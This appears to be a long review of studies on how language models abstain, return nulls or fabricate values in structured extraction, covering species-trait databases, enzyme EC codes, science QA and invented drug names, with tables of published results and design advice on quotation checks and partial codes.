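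No published experiment appears to separate these explanations, but three other studies bear on them. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) asked seven models to rate people's pain from transcripts. The speakers had been reading neutral sentences, such as one about a canoe, with one hand in cold or warm water. The requested JSON listed a pain score, which could be null, before a field for abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B still abstained on 90.7% of these transcripts, and the other six models on at least 99%. When speakers stated their pain as a number, each model extracted it correctly at least 93.9% of the time.

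Pain is a feeling, like sentiment, and the decision to abstain did not come first, so a small model can abstain without a factual question or an opening decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the six most careful models, although it had invented reactions to most of Usman's posts. The more important difference may be that a sentence about a canoe gives a model much less to guess from than a post with thousands of likes.

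This caution was easily lost when prompts pressed for a number, for example by claiming that a doctor needed it immediately and that abstaining was not an option. De and Pavuluri report a confident fabrication rate of 76% for Llama 3.1 8B under pressure, compared with at most 15% for five of the other models.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports the explanation based on the type of question. When models were asked about facts that the prompt never stated, none of their 5,760 responses contained an invented specific answer, regardless of the prompt's format.

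*Repair, Not Improvement* suggests that a single decision is not enough by itself. Its models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten software tools or "None". When no tool was suitable, they chose "None" in only 35.5 to 63.5% of cases under constrained decoding, up to 29.5 percentage points less often than when they could write freely. They had ten alternatives to "None", while GRAB-RAG had only one alternative to "abstain".

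Researchers could compare the two designs directly by adding a decision field to Usman's schema, or by replacing GRAB-RAG's decision field with an answer field that accepts null. Until someone does, developers who use small models have reason to try both designs on their own documents.

### Science questions without an answer

An earlier study, *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024), showed that abstention depends on whether the passage is missing or irrelevant. The researchers gave six models questions with the right passage, no passage or a random irrelevant one, and told them to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. On general questions from Wikipedia that had an answer in the original passage, GPT-4o abstained in 40% of cases without a passage and in 100% with an irrelevant one. On biomedical questions from PubMedQA, the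 older model Flan-T5 never abstained without a passage but did so in 91.5% of cases with an irrelevant one.

An irrelevant passage may make it more obvious that the answer is missing, while a model given no passage may answer from memory. GRAB-RAG's missing condition always supplies passages, so its low fabrication rates may not apply when a search returns nothing. In Huang and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-3.5 invented patients mostly when it was given blank pages.

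Yes-or-no questions were harder for the models. When Wen and colleagues supplied an irrelevant passage with questions from BioASQ, a second biomedical set, none of the six models ever abstained. They tended to answer "no" instead, which is the error OpenAI warns about in its advice on missing evidence.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SciCUEval*, tested absent information on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 11,343 questions about scientific texts, tables and networks of linked facts, and about 2,000 of them have no answer in the supplied material. To make the task realistic, they surrounded the questions with similar but irrelevant entries, usually 200 to 300 for tables and networks and five for texts. They report how often each model declined to answer:

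| Model | Declined when the answer was absent | Correct when asked to find a stated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9% | 75.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best of all 18 models at finding facts but still answered 88% of the questions that had no answer. The amount of irrelevant material doesn't explain the low rates of abstention. GPT-4o declined 58% of the unanswerable questions about a table of material properties, but none of those about biology papers, where it had only a few passages to read.

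These results make it harder to attribute the contrast with Usman's experiment to the type of question. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fabricated answers to more than 90% of Yu and colleagues' unanswerable questions, even though these were factual. The answer format may have contributed to the fabrication. The prompt specified the type of question and the form of the answer, and some questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which gives a model less opportunity to decline than a field that offers "abstain".

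A system can also leave the decision to a separate program. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) checked scientific claims this way. A language model splits each claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model, of the kind used in Setiawan's contradiction check, compares each condition with the evidence. Fixed rules then turn the results into "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information".

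The system was right on only about 40% of scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. The published scores imply that "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim in this test, because a version that always gave that label scored 100% and a version that had to reach a verdict scored 0%. The full system therefore supported or refuted about 60% of the claims when the evidence justified neither. Its score was almost the same with all six language models tested, probably because the second model judged the evidence in every case.

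Abdaljalil and colleagues then let the system withhold its least confident results and conclude that this greatly reduces errors. Withholding the least confident fifth lowered the error rate on SciFact from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, however, withholding the least confident fifth slightly raised the error rate for all six models, for example from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o mini.

The way the system calculates confidence may be part of the cause. It uses only the condition with the clearest evidence for or against it, so a claim can receive high confidence even if the evidence never mentions its other conditions. Similarly, a single confidence score for a whole data record could be high because one value is well documented, even if several others are invented. Recording the decision to abstain, and any confidence score, separately for each value avoids this, but it again requires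 the field-by-field choices that the small models in Usman's experiment handled badly.

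## Requiring a quotation for every value: a database of species traits

Requiring a quotation for each value lets software check the value against the source instead of relying on the model's judgement alone. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used this check to build a database of 5.5 million facts about tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. The model could leave any field empty and did so in 37% of cases. The software still couldn't find the quotation for about 15% of the values the model gave.

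### One species, 25 fields

The source is an online encyclopedia with a Chinese text of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 characters on each of 409,880 species. Wang listed 39 traits. Eighteen apply to every species, and plants, aquatic species and pets each have seven more of their own, so the model has 25 fields to fill for each species.

Take an invented houseplant. Its text says that it grows on the shaded rainforest floor and "does not tolerate temperatures below 12 °C", but nothing about whether it is poisonous. The procedure is as follows:

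1. The software sends the text and the 25 fields to MiMo-v2.5, a language model from Xiaomi. Each field has its own limits. The minimum temperature must be a whole number from −10 to 30, for example, and toxicity to pets must be one of five levels from "non_toxic" to "deadly".
2. For each value, the model returns a quotation, the section it comes from, a short reason and a confidence label.
3. If the text doesn't support a value, or the model's confidence is low, the prompt tells it to return null. Toxicity to pets should be null here.
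4. The software searches the text for each quotation and rejects the value unless it finds an exact match.
5. The software also rejects any value outside the permitted list or range, and stores the rest.

One of the stored records, in English and slightly shortened, could be

`{"trait": "min_temperature_c", "value": 12, "quote": "does not tolerate temperatures below 12 °C", "section": "habitat", "confidence": "high"}`

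Because the software applies the lists only after the model has answered, they can't block a null the way constrained decoding can.

### What happened to 10.84 million cells

The table shows the outcome for all the cells in 433,716 successful runs. Some species went through more than one run, and the database keeps only one copy of each repeated result.

| Outcome | Cells | Share | Average per run |
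|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5,745,167 | 52.99% | 13.2 |
| Left null by the model | 4,062,439 | 37.47% | 9.4 |
| Quotation not in the source | 1,025,226 | 9.46% | 2.4 |
| Value not permitted | 9,546 | 0.09% | 0.02 |

The 9.46% includes the nulls in its denominator. Without them, the model offered 6,779,939 values, and the share that failed the quotation check is

1,025,226 ÷ 6,779,939 ≈ 15.1%

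A developer who relied only on letting the model return null would have kept these million values, about two per species. The model often left fields empty, but when it gave a value, it couldn't always point to a passage.

A model can read a value correctly and then shorten or paraphrase the passage, and Wang didn't check how many of the rejected values were wrong, so this 15% is not a fabrication rate. The share of values outside the permitted lists is even less informative about accuracy.

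Nobody labelled a sample of the texts by hand, so we also don't know how many of the nulls were right. Some clearly were, because the same list of traits is used for every species and includes flowering and fruiting periods, which a tortoise doesn't have. The database gives toxicity to pets for no more than 6,690 species, which suggests the model avoided guessing, but it may also have missed warnings that were in the texts.

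### Why stored quotations failed a later audit

If the filter worked as described, every stored quotation should be in the source. Wang later searched for all 5,427,588 of them and found only 90.12%, which leaves 536,231 missing. Wang's paper offers two reasons:

- About 246,000 records cite a "quick card", a set of separate fields for facts such as a species' status under CITES, the treaty that restricts trade in endangered species. The audit searched only the encyclopedia text.
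- The database puts a backslash before each double quotation mark in the text, so the search can't match a passage that contains one.

Without the CITES field, which accounts for 37% of the misses, the share rises to 93.49%.

The backslashes could explain why a quotation passed the filter and failed the audit, if the filter searched the text without them. The quick card can't explain this, because the filter was supposed to search the same encyclopedia text as the audit and should have rejected quotations from the card. Even if every quick-card record is a miss, about 290,000 other misses remain, and there is no count of how many contain quotation marks. The filter may have searched more text than the description suggests. If so, the quotations may be genuine, but a reader can't confirm them from the encyclopedia text alone.

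Another 62,293 records have no quotation, and about 54,600 of these are in the CITES field. That field allows the entry "not_mentioned", and no passage can prove that a text doesn't mention something. Empty quotations may also have passed the filter automatically, since most programming languages treat an empty string as part of any text. Developers who copy this design should reject empty quotations and separately handle entries that report an absence.

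### A faithful copy of an unreliable text

The quotation check also can't detect errors in the source, which was itself written by a language model, Qwen3.6-plus. A genuine quotation shows only that MiMo copied what Qwen had written. Wang acknowledges this and leaves the accuracy of the text to a companion paper, *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (Wang, 2026), but that paper validates names and identifiers and puts the encyclopedia's other content out of scope. It applies a stricter check to names proposed by a model, accepting a Chinese name only if the English name the model gives with it exactly matches an authoritative name for the same species.

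The extracted data include a daytime enclosure temperature for 87,857 of 89,521 pet species (98%). Keepers seem unlikely to have established one for so many reptiles, amphibians and spiders, so Qwen may have generalised from related species or invented some of the figures in the text. A species also qualifies for the database only if its text has all seven standard sections, such as habitat and propagation, which works much like a required field for the model that writes the text.

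### Real quotations that support the wrong value

Even a genuine quotation from a reliable text may not support the value next to it. To test this, Wang read 100 random records, half with high and half with medium confidence, and judged that the quotation supported the value in all of them. The sample excluded four safety-related traits: toxicity to humans, toxicity to pets, physical hazards and CITES status. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 96.3%, so up to 3.7% of such values could still lack support, or nearly 190,000 of the 5.06 million records outside the four traits. Wang, who founded the encyclopedia and knew how the system worked, was the only rater.

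Wang separately checked 50 toxicity records and accepted all of them. The sample included only records that the model had labeled high confidence, a label it gave to 41% of its values for toxicity to pets and 50% of those for toxicity to humans. No human had reviewed the full database when Wang published these results.

Some traits also leave room for judgement. The database holds results from more than one version of the system for 2,064 combinations of species and trait, and the results differ for 546 of these. Most differences are in wording or in which items a list includes, but one version rated a plant's popularity as "common" and another as "very common". Versions can infer different values even when they quote the same text.

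Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, found a clearer failure when they had two models fill 76 fields from Chinese records of vibration tests on satellite parts. The records limit how strongly the part may respond to 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity), but give no number for the level at which the test aborts. Without a quotation requirement, the model Qwen-plus entered 65 g as the abort level in all five versions of the records tested.

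When the prompt required a quotation for every value, Qwen-plus made this mistake in only two of the five versions. In those two, it quoted a sentence that does contain "65 g", so a general check of the words and numbers accepted the value. The researchers had to add a rule for this one field requiring the quotation to mention aborting. A follow-up question like Polak and Morgan's, asking whether 65 g is the abort level, might also have caught the error.

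A quotation check also can't detect what a value leaves out. Wu and colleagues planted errors in a correct record, one of which was to remove one of the three directions of vibration from a list. The quotation was still genuine. Of the two checks on whether a value was supported, only the comparison with the other model's answer caught the omission.

### Correct values lost to the check

The satellite experiment also measured how many correct values a quotation check can remove. Across both models and all five versions of the records, the full check set 61 fields to null, of which 53 had been correct and 8 wrong. Most of the correct values failed because the model had abbreviated the quotation or left out part of it. In one version with a changed layout, the check removed 20 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's values, all of them correct.

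This ratio can't be applied to the million values rejected from the species database, because the two models made very few errors on the satellite records and the check had little to remove except correct values. The result does show that a failed quotation is weak evidence of a wrong value when the model is accurate.

Wu and colleagues recovered some of the losses with two changes. The software accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if every fragment occurs in the source in the right order, and it asks the model once more about fields whose quotations still fail. Under their strictest policy, which rejects a field if it fails either the quotation check or the comparison between models, the number of correct records blocked dropped from 5 to 1 out of 20.

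Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, lost correct values for a different reason. They used Qwen3-32B to extract search terms, eligibility criteria and study counts from the full texts of 72,678 reviews. Their software compared each quotation with the source, allowing small differences for scanning errors. A second model, MiniCheck, then judged whether the quotation supported the value. If either check failed, the software set the field to null, and the extraction model tried all the empty fields once more. Every new answer had to pass the same checks, unlike the answers to repeated requests in Kataoka and colleagues' study.

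They then compared 60 records with the original papers: 20 mostly filled, 20 partly filled and 20 mostly empty. The pipeline worked best on the mostly filled records, whose papers had clear headings such as "Search Strategy". In many of the partly filled records, the model had found the right information but the checks had erased it, typically because the evidence was spread over several sentences. For example, a paper may describe its eligibility criteria in two places, and neither passage alone supports the whole entry. The mostly empty records were usually correct, because the documents were corrections, supplements or registrations and had no methods to extract.

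Achkar and colleagues give no accuracy percentage for the extraction. They chose to lose some correct values to get fewer unsupported ones, which is reasonable for a corpus too large to check by hand. But a user who finds an empty field can't tell whether the paper omits the information or the check removed it. A developer could avoid this by storing the reason for each null, such as "not found by the model" or "quotation rejected". They could also let the model give several separate quotations for one value.

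### Accuracy figures and the fields they leave out

Mortezaagha et al. (2026), in *From chaos to clarity*, do report accuracy. Their system extracts data from 734 articles about measuring blood levels of certain anticoagulants. The schema uses fixed lists for many fields, and the prompts tell the model, Mistral OCR 3, not to guess, to return null when information is missing or ambiguous, and to quote the sentence behind each key decision. Two reviewers together checked 50 articles and counted a value as correct only if it matched the article and the quotation supported it. These are some of the results before and after an expert helped revise the schema and prompts:

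| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definitions and length of follow-up | 33% | 95% |
| Clinical outcomes, such as bleeding | 50% | 100% |
| Reason for measuring the drug level | 70% | 90% |
| Study design | 75% | 100% |
| Numeric thresholds for drug levels | 100% | 100% |

The system already required quotations and nulls, so the gains came from clearer definitions, wider lists of permitted values and stricter rules about what not to infer. One revision added an explicit "None/NA" for articles that measured no clinical outcomes. Its separate effect is unknown, because the reviewers scored all the revisions together. They also left out any field that an article didn't report, so the figures don't measure how often the model filled a field that should have been empty. The reviewers were not blinded, and there was no comparison with another system.

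Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, had to deal with fields that the model left out altogether. Their dataset describes 4,383 experiments in cold spraying, a way of making metal parts and coatings by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to return 144 fields for each experiment, without quotations. When a field was missing from its output, the article might not mention that detail, or the model might have overlooked it. The researchers used these rules to decide:

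- For optional steps, such as hammering the metal with larger particles during spraying, the model also recorded whether the step took place. If it answered "false" and omitted the details, the software filled them in as empty.
- If the output contained an unexpected field with a similar name, the software renamed it. For example, it changed "Laser_PWR_Value" to "Laser_Power_Value".
- If the record still didn't fit the schema, a person extracted the article's data again.

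The last rule sent 40 articles to people. Eight had no experiments that belonged in the dataset, and the other 32 yielded 122 experiments that the model had missed. Missing fields were therefore a useful warning of larger errors, and software that silently filled them with null would have hidden that warning.

To test the remaining output, the researchers labelled 20 random articles by hand. Accuracy was 94.55% across all fields of the experiments the model found. Excluding empty fields, precision was 84.95% and recall was 79.07%. Accuracy was higher partly because it counts the fields that the model correctly left empty, and many fields cover details that most articles don't report.

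Much of the missing information appeared only in figures, which the system couldn't read. The model also often filled catch-all fields that people had left empty, such as a description of additional manufacturing processes, but it did this by repeating information from elsewhere in the record rather than inventing it. Price and colleagues don't report how often the model filled the other fields that should have been empty, so the fabrication rate is unknown.

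## Valid codes without knowledge: classifying enzymes from memory

Software can't check a quotation when a model answers from memory, because there is no document to check it against. It can still check whether the answer is on a list of permitted values, but a wrong answer may be on the list too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge before Reasoning*, tested such a list on enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. When five models had to choose from valid enzyme codes, the share of valid codes rose from 80.3% to 100%, but mean accuracy on the full code fell from 6.0% to 4.7%. The models could also stop partway and give a less specific code, an option between a full code and null.

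### A tree with 4,963 end points

Biochemists classify enzymes by the reaction they catalyse, using Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers. Each has four parts, and each part narrows the one before. Garapati, Zaru and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster*, give this example, where a dash marks a level left open:

- 2.-.-.- covers transferases, which move a chemical group from one molecule to another.
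- 2.7.-.- covers transferases that move a phosphate group.
- 2.7.1.- covers those that attach it to an alcohol group.
- 2.7.1.11 is one specific enzyme, 6-phosphofructokinase.

The codes form a tree with 7 classes, about 73 subclasses, about 245 sub-subclasses and, in the version Li and colleagues used, 4,963 complete codes. A model can easily write a code that looks right but doesn't exist, such as 2.7.1.9999. A schema that requires only four numbers separated by dots would accept it.

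The fourth number is also the hardest to work out. The first three describe the chemistry, but the last is only a serial number (Green and Karp, 2005, *Genome annotation errors in pathway databases due to semantic ambiguity*). A model can infer 2.7 from a phosphate transfer, but it must have learned that 6-phosphofructokinase is number 11. Kalai and colleagues predict frequent errors on arbitrary facts of this kind.

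### Writing a code or choosing one

In *CARE*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to name the code for a given protein. It got 0.0% of the full codes right in all three sets of enzymes. BLASTp, a standard program that searches a database for similar proteins, got between 35% and 81%. Yang and colleagues noted that ChatGPT often seemed to hallucinate because their prompt forced it to answer.

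Li and colleagues reused these 1,349 enzymes for EC-Reason-Bench, a benchmark published in July 2026. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, all of which reason before they answer. In the closed-book tests, each model received the protein's amino acid sequence and a few properties calculated from it, such as length and electric charge, but not the protein's name or database identifier.

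With free generation, the model wrote a complete code in one go, with no list of codes and no option to abstain. The alternative was to choose level by level:

1. The model sees the seven classes and an escape value, UNSURE.
2. It writes two to four sentences of reasoning, picks an option and states its confidence.
3. The software draws up the next list, with at most ten valid entries plus UNSURE. Most of the wrong entries come from the branch the model has just chosen.
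4. The model continues until it reaches the fourth level or picks UNSURE. In the second case, the system returns the code down to the last level chosen.

The right entry is on the list as long as every earlier choice was correct, so the task is much easier than finding one code among 4,963. But the model can't recover from a wrong choice, because the later lists don't include the right branch. For one enzyme with the code 1.5.1.54, GPT-5.5 chose class 5 at the first step and ended at 5.1.1.3, a real code for a different kind of reaction.

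### More valid codes, fewer correct ones

The table shows the closed-book results. The last column gives the average number of levels, from 0 to 4, that a model filled before it stopped:

| Model | Valid codes, free generation | Full code correct, free generation | Full code correct, level by level | Levels filled, level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 2.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 2.74 |
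| GLM-5.2 | 53.7% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 1.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.92 |
| Mean | 80.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.00 |

Accuracy rose for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went furthest down the tree, and fell for the three models that stopped earlier. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of the format depends on how readily a model abstains.

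That explanation is plausible, but it is based on five models, and mean accuracy fell only because of DeepSeek. The mean for the other four rose from 3.6% to 4.7%. DeepSeek's accuracy with free generation was unusually high, and Li and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some of the enzymes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a list of valid codes generally lowers accuracy.

The result shows that a valid code is poor evidence of knowledge. The 100% validity rate follows from the design, since the lists contain only valid codes, and even the best model got only 12.3% of the full codes right. The format replaced nonexistent codes with real codes or abstentions. A real but wrong code is worse for a database than a nonexistent one, which a simple lookup would catch.

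Not all the invalid answers were invented codes. GLM-5.2 filled only 2.35 levels on average with free generation, which suggests that many of its answers contained no complete code.

Another prompt guided the models through the chemistry behind each part of the code and listed known patterns in the protein's sequence, but this didn't help either. Mean accuracy was 4.0%, and only 58.5% of answers were valid codes. For the enzyme 1.5.1.54, one of the listed patterns was a chance match, which led GPT-5.5 to the wrong class.

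### How the score treats UNSURE

Li and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each level:

accuracy at a level = enzymes for which the model filled that level correctly ÷ all enzymes

Suppose the correct code is 1.1.1.1. A model that answers 1.1.1.- and one that answers 1.1.1.27 both get credit for the first three levels and none for the fourth. The score for the full code therefore penalises a wrong guess no more than a blank, just like the right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model that picks UNSURE at the first step gets no credit at any level.

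A second score, hierarchical F1, gives more credit for a partial code. It combines the share of the model's levels that are correct with the share of the true levels that the model found. By this score, choosing level by level helped three of the five models instead of two. GLM-5.2's score rose from 0.061 to 0.102, although its accuracy on full codes had fallen. DeepSeek and Qwen3 still did worse, because they often stopped too early to earn much credit.

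### Three reasoning chains and a vote

Li and colleagues also use software to determine where to stop. The model works through the tree three times, and the software compares the results from the top down. It accepts an entry if at least half of the passes chose that entry and the entry continues the code accepted so far, and it stops when no entry meets both conditions.

Suppose the three chains end at 1.1.1.1, 1.1.1.27 and 1.1.1.37, the codes for alcohol, lactate and malate dehydrogenase:

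| Level | Votes | Largest share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 3 | Accept 1 |
| 2 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 3 of 3 | Accept 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1.1, 1.1.1, 1.1.1 | 3 of 3 | Accept 1.1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1.1.1, 1.1.1.27, 1.1.1.37 | 1 of 3 | Stop |

The system returns 1.1.1.-, even though no chain picked UNSURE. If two chains had agreed on the fourth number, it would have returned the full code.

Decision theory supports the threshold of one half. Suppose the error of an answer is the number of steps in the tree between it and the truth. Going down one more level removes a step if the entry is right and adds a step if it is wrong, so it reduces the expected error only when the entry is more than 50% likely to be right. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) proves a general version, in which each level of detail carries an extra penalty *c* and the threshold becomes (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.8,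 for instance, the system should go deeper only when the entry is more than 90% likely to be right. A developer who considers a wrong code much worse than a partial one can raise the threshold.

But a share of three votes is only a rough estimate of a probability, and chains from the same model can share a mistake. The table shows what the vote let through in the closed-book test. The counts follow from the published percentages:

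| Model | Full codes after voting | Correct | Selective accuracy | Correct with free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 59 | 73% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 385 | 178 | 46% | 113 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 237 | 45 | 19% | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11 | 2 | 18% | 14 |

Voting cut DeepSeek's accuracy over all 1,349 enzymes from 15.9% to 4.4%, but it also removed nearly all the wrong codes. Free generation had produced 215 correct codes and more than 1,000 wrong ones, while voting left 59 correct and 22 wrong. If each correct code earned one point and each wrong code lost one, DeepSeek would score below −800 with free generation and +37 with voting. However, voting abstained far too often, losing at least 156 codes that the same model could write correctly.

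GPT-5.5's results show that agreement between chains can be unreliable. At least two of its three chains agreed on each of the 237 codes, but 192 of those codes were wrong.

Voting made the stated confidence less misleading. Li and colleagues measured this with the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers when answers are grouped by confidence. Across the five models, voting reduced the error from 61 to 39 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 4.7% to 4.3%. DeepSeek improved most, from 42 to 11 points, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 62 to 50. For most models, a developer still couldn't use the closed-book confidence to decide which codes to keep.

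### What retrieved evidence changed

Li and colleagues repeated the tests with a prompt that listed similar proteins from a database of other enzymes, each with its EC number and a similarity score. With free generation, mean accuracy on the full code rose from 6.0% to 72.0%, and the five models scored within three points of one another. The share of valid codes rose to 98.2%, even though the models had no list to choose from. Choosing level by level gave a mean accuracy of 71.6%.

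The evidence usually contained the answer. For one enzyme that GPT-5.5 had classified wrongly from memory, a single search returned three similar proteins, all with the correct code. A simple program that took the codes of the most similar proteins, without a language model, reached 72.3%. When the closest match in the database shared less than 30% of its sequence with the enzyme, the models' accuracy with free generation was only 28%.

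Abstention worked far better under these conditions. With evidence and voting, the models gave a full code for about 81% of enzymes, and about 90% of those codes were correct. Out of 100 enzymes, that is about 73 correct codes, 8 wrong ones and 19 partial codes or blanks. Free generation gave about 72 correct codes, and nearly all the rest were wrong. The option to stop therefore removed most of the errors with almost no loss of correct codes, whereas DeepSeek had lost most of its correct answers when it used this option from memory.

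The models' stated confidence also became useful. In another version of the test, the models chose which searches to run, and their calibration error averaged about 10 points. Keeping only the answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy to 85–90%. GLM-5.2 was best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although it had produced the fewest valid codes from memory.

Evidence can also mislead the model. In one set of 148 enzymes, experiments had corrected the codes, but similar proteins in the database still carried the old ones. For one of these enzymes, whose correct code is 1.1.1.48, GPT-5.5 answered 1.1.1.100 from memory, 1.1.1.175 when the prompt listed the evidence and 1.1.1.311 when it ran its own searches. All three are wrong only in the fourth number, so 1.1.1.- would have been a better answer. On its last attempt, the model gave the fourth number a confidence of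 0.47, so a rule that dropped any level below 0.5 would have returned the partial code.

### Partial codes in a database

A partial code keeps information that a null would discard, and someone can complete it later. *Genome-wide metabolic re-annotation of Ashbya gossypii* added detail for 35 fungal genes that had only partial codes. One went from 1.-.-.- to 1.16.3.1.

Other software has to read the partial code correctly, though, and biologists found out long before language models that it often doesn't. Green and Karp give two reasons a scientist might enter 2.1.1.-, the code for enzymes that transfer a methyl group. The scientist may not know which methyl transfer the enzyme performs, or may know the exact reaction but find that the committee that assigns the numbers hasn't numbered it yet.

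A partial code identifies only the group an enzyme belongs to, but several databases treated a shared partial code as if it meant a shared reaction. KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, had 17 reactions labelled 1.1.1.-. It linked three genes of the bacterium *E. coli* to 15 of these reactions, although experiments had shown that two of the genes each had a different single function. Green and Karp found this type of error in 6.8% of KEGG's links between *E. coli* genes and reactions.

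Other users drop partial codes. *Critical assessment of human metabolic pathway databases* excluded 83 of them from a comparison of five databases because their meaning was ambiguous, so they were no more useful there than nulls.

As with a null, the record should state the reason for the gap, for example like this:

`{"ec_number": "1.1.1.-", "levels_given": 3, "reason": "model unsure of fourth number"}`

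Any program that reads the record can then tell a partial code from a complete one without having to interpret the dash.

### Data without a ready-made tree

Dates and places also have natural levels of detail, such as day, month and year for a date. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four open-weight models when and where well-known people were born and died. One prompt told the models to give the most detailed reliable answer, a coarser one if the details were uncertain, and to abstain if nothing was reliable. For dates, this prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.9%, but changed the three smaller models' accuracy by little more than a percentage point at most. For places, Ministral 3 3B's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 36.6%.

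The smaller models often gave a specific date when only a less precise answer would have been correct. When Ellinger and Groh cut Ministral's dates down to the year, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 74.5%. They chose the year after seeing which level of precision scored best on the test, so the gain is somewhat overstated. A developer who needs only the year can still ask for just the year. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, the three smaller models chose a level of precision better than they did when prompted, but fine-tuning takes more work than rewriting a prompt.

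Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a text into single claims and have the model write a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful one, instead of using a fixed hierarchy. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". The model states its confidence in every version, and the software keeps the most specific one with confidence above a threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. They measured the average error rate across different amounts of retained information. Making doubtful claims vaguer lowered that rate by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects, compared with deleting them.

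A vague claim is easier to get right, so a fair comparison also has to measure what it is worth. Goren and colleagues use this formula:

information = 1 − log(number of entries that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of all entries)

The database Wikidata includes about 12.4 million people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has a value of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of 0.28. The same formula applies to enzymes. An average sub-subclass contains about 20 of the 4,963 codes, so a correct code with three levels has a value of about 0.65, compared with 1 for a full code and 0 for a null. The value of 1.1.1.- is lower because that group is unusually large, with serial numbers past 300.

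Goren and colleagues tested running text, where a vaguer phrase fits easily. A table column needs a format for vaguer answers. A model unsure of a band gap could give "2 to 3 eV", but the schema would need separate fields for the lower and upper limits, and anyone averaging the column would have to decide how to handle the range. None of these studies tested numerical ranges for scientific measurements. A true-or-false field has no coarser answer, so a model that doesn't know can only guess or abstain.

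## An "I don't know" option for recalled facts: elements, drugs and finance

A model that recalls only part of an enzyme code can give the first three of its four numbers, but for most recalled facts, such as a melting point or a drug's half-life, it has to give a value or abstain. A prompt can make abstaining easier by listing "I don't know" as a permitted answer. In closed-book tests, this option removes most wrong answers but can also remove most correct ones.

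### Melting points that do not exist

In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) prompted small open-weight models for the melting points of the chemical elements. These were base models, which have only been pretrained and continue whatever text they are given. The prompt therefore set a pattern with two statements, that pi is 3.14 and that ice melts at 273.15 K.

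Of three models with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones got more elements right. But all three gave a melting point for helium, which never freezes at normal pressure. They also gave melting points for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to measure their melting points.

Both statements in the prompt contained a number, so the prompt had no example of a missing value. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest adding the sentence "If no value exists, provide NaN" or the example "The melting temperature of Helium is NaN". NaN, short for "not a number", is a common marker for missing numbers in scientific software. The researchers write that such prompts can reduce false values, but they don't report measuring the effect of either addition.

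The example seems more promising for a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. A test would have to leave out helium, because the example contains that answer, and count the ordinary metals that the model now marks as NaN.

NaN in this sense means that no value exists, which is different from "I don't know". Helium has no melting point at normal pressure, whereas a rare metal has one that the model may be unable to recall. As with other nulls, the record should show which meaning applies.

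### Invented drugs and materials

The World Health Organization standardises many endings of drug names. For example, "-cillin" marks a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and searched Google to check that no such drugs existed.

They gave these names to ten models in two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to say what the drug was. It could choose the definition that matched the ending, one of two unrelated definitions, or "non-existent drug". In the open task, the model answered a question such as whether the drug was effective for a certain condition. For three models with 7 billion parameters, the published results on 653 invented names work out as follows:

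| Model | Chose the matching definition | Treated the drug as real in the open task |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 33% | 71% |

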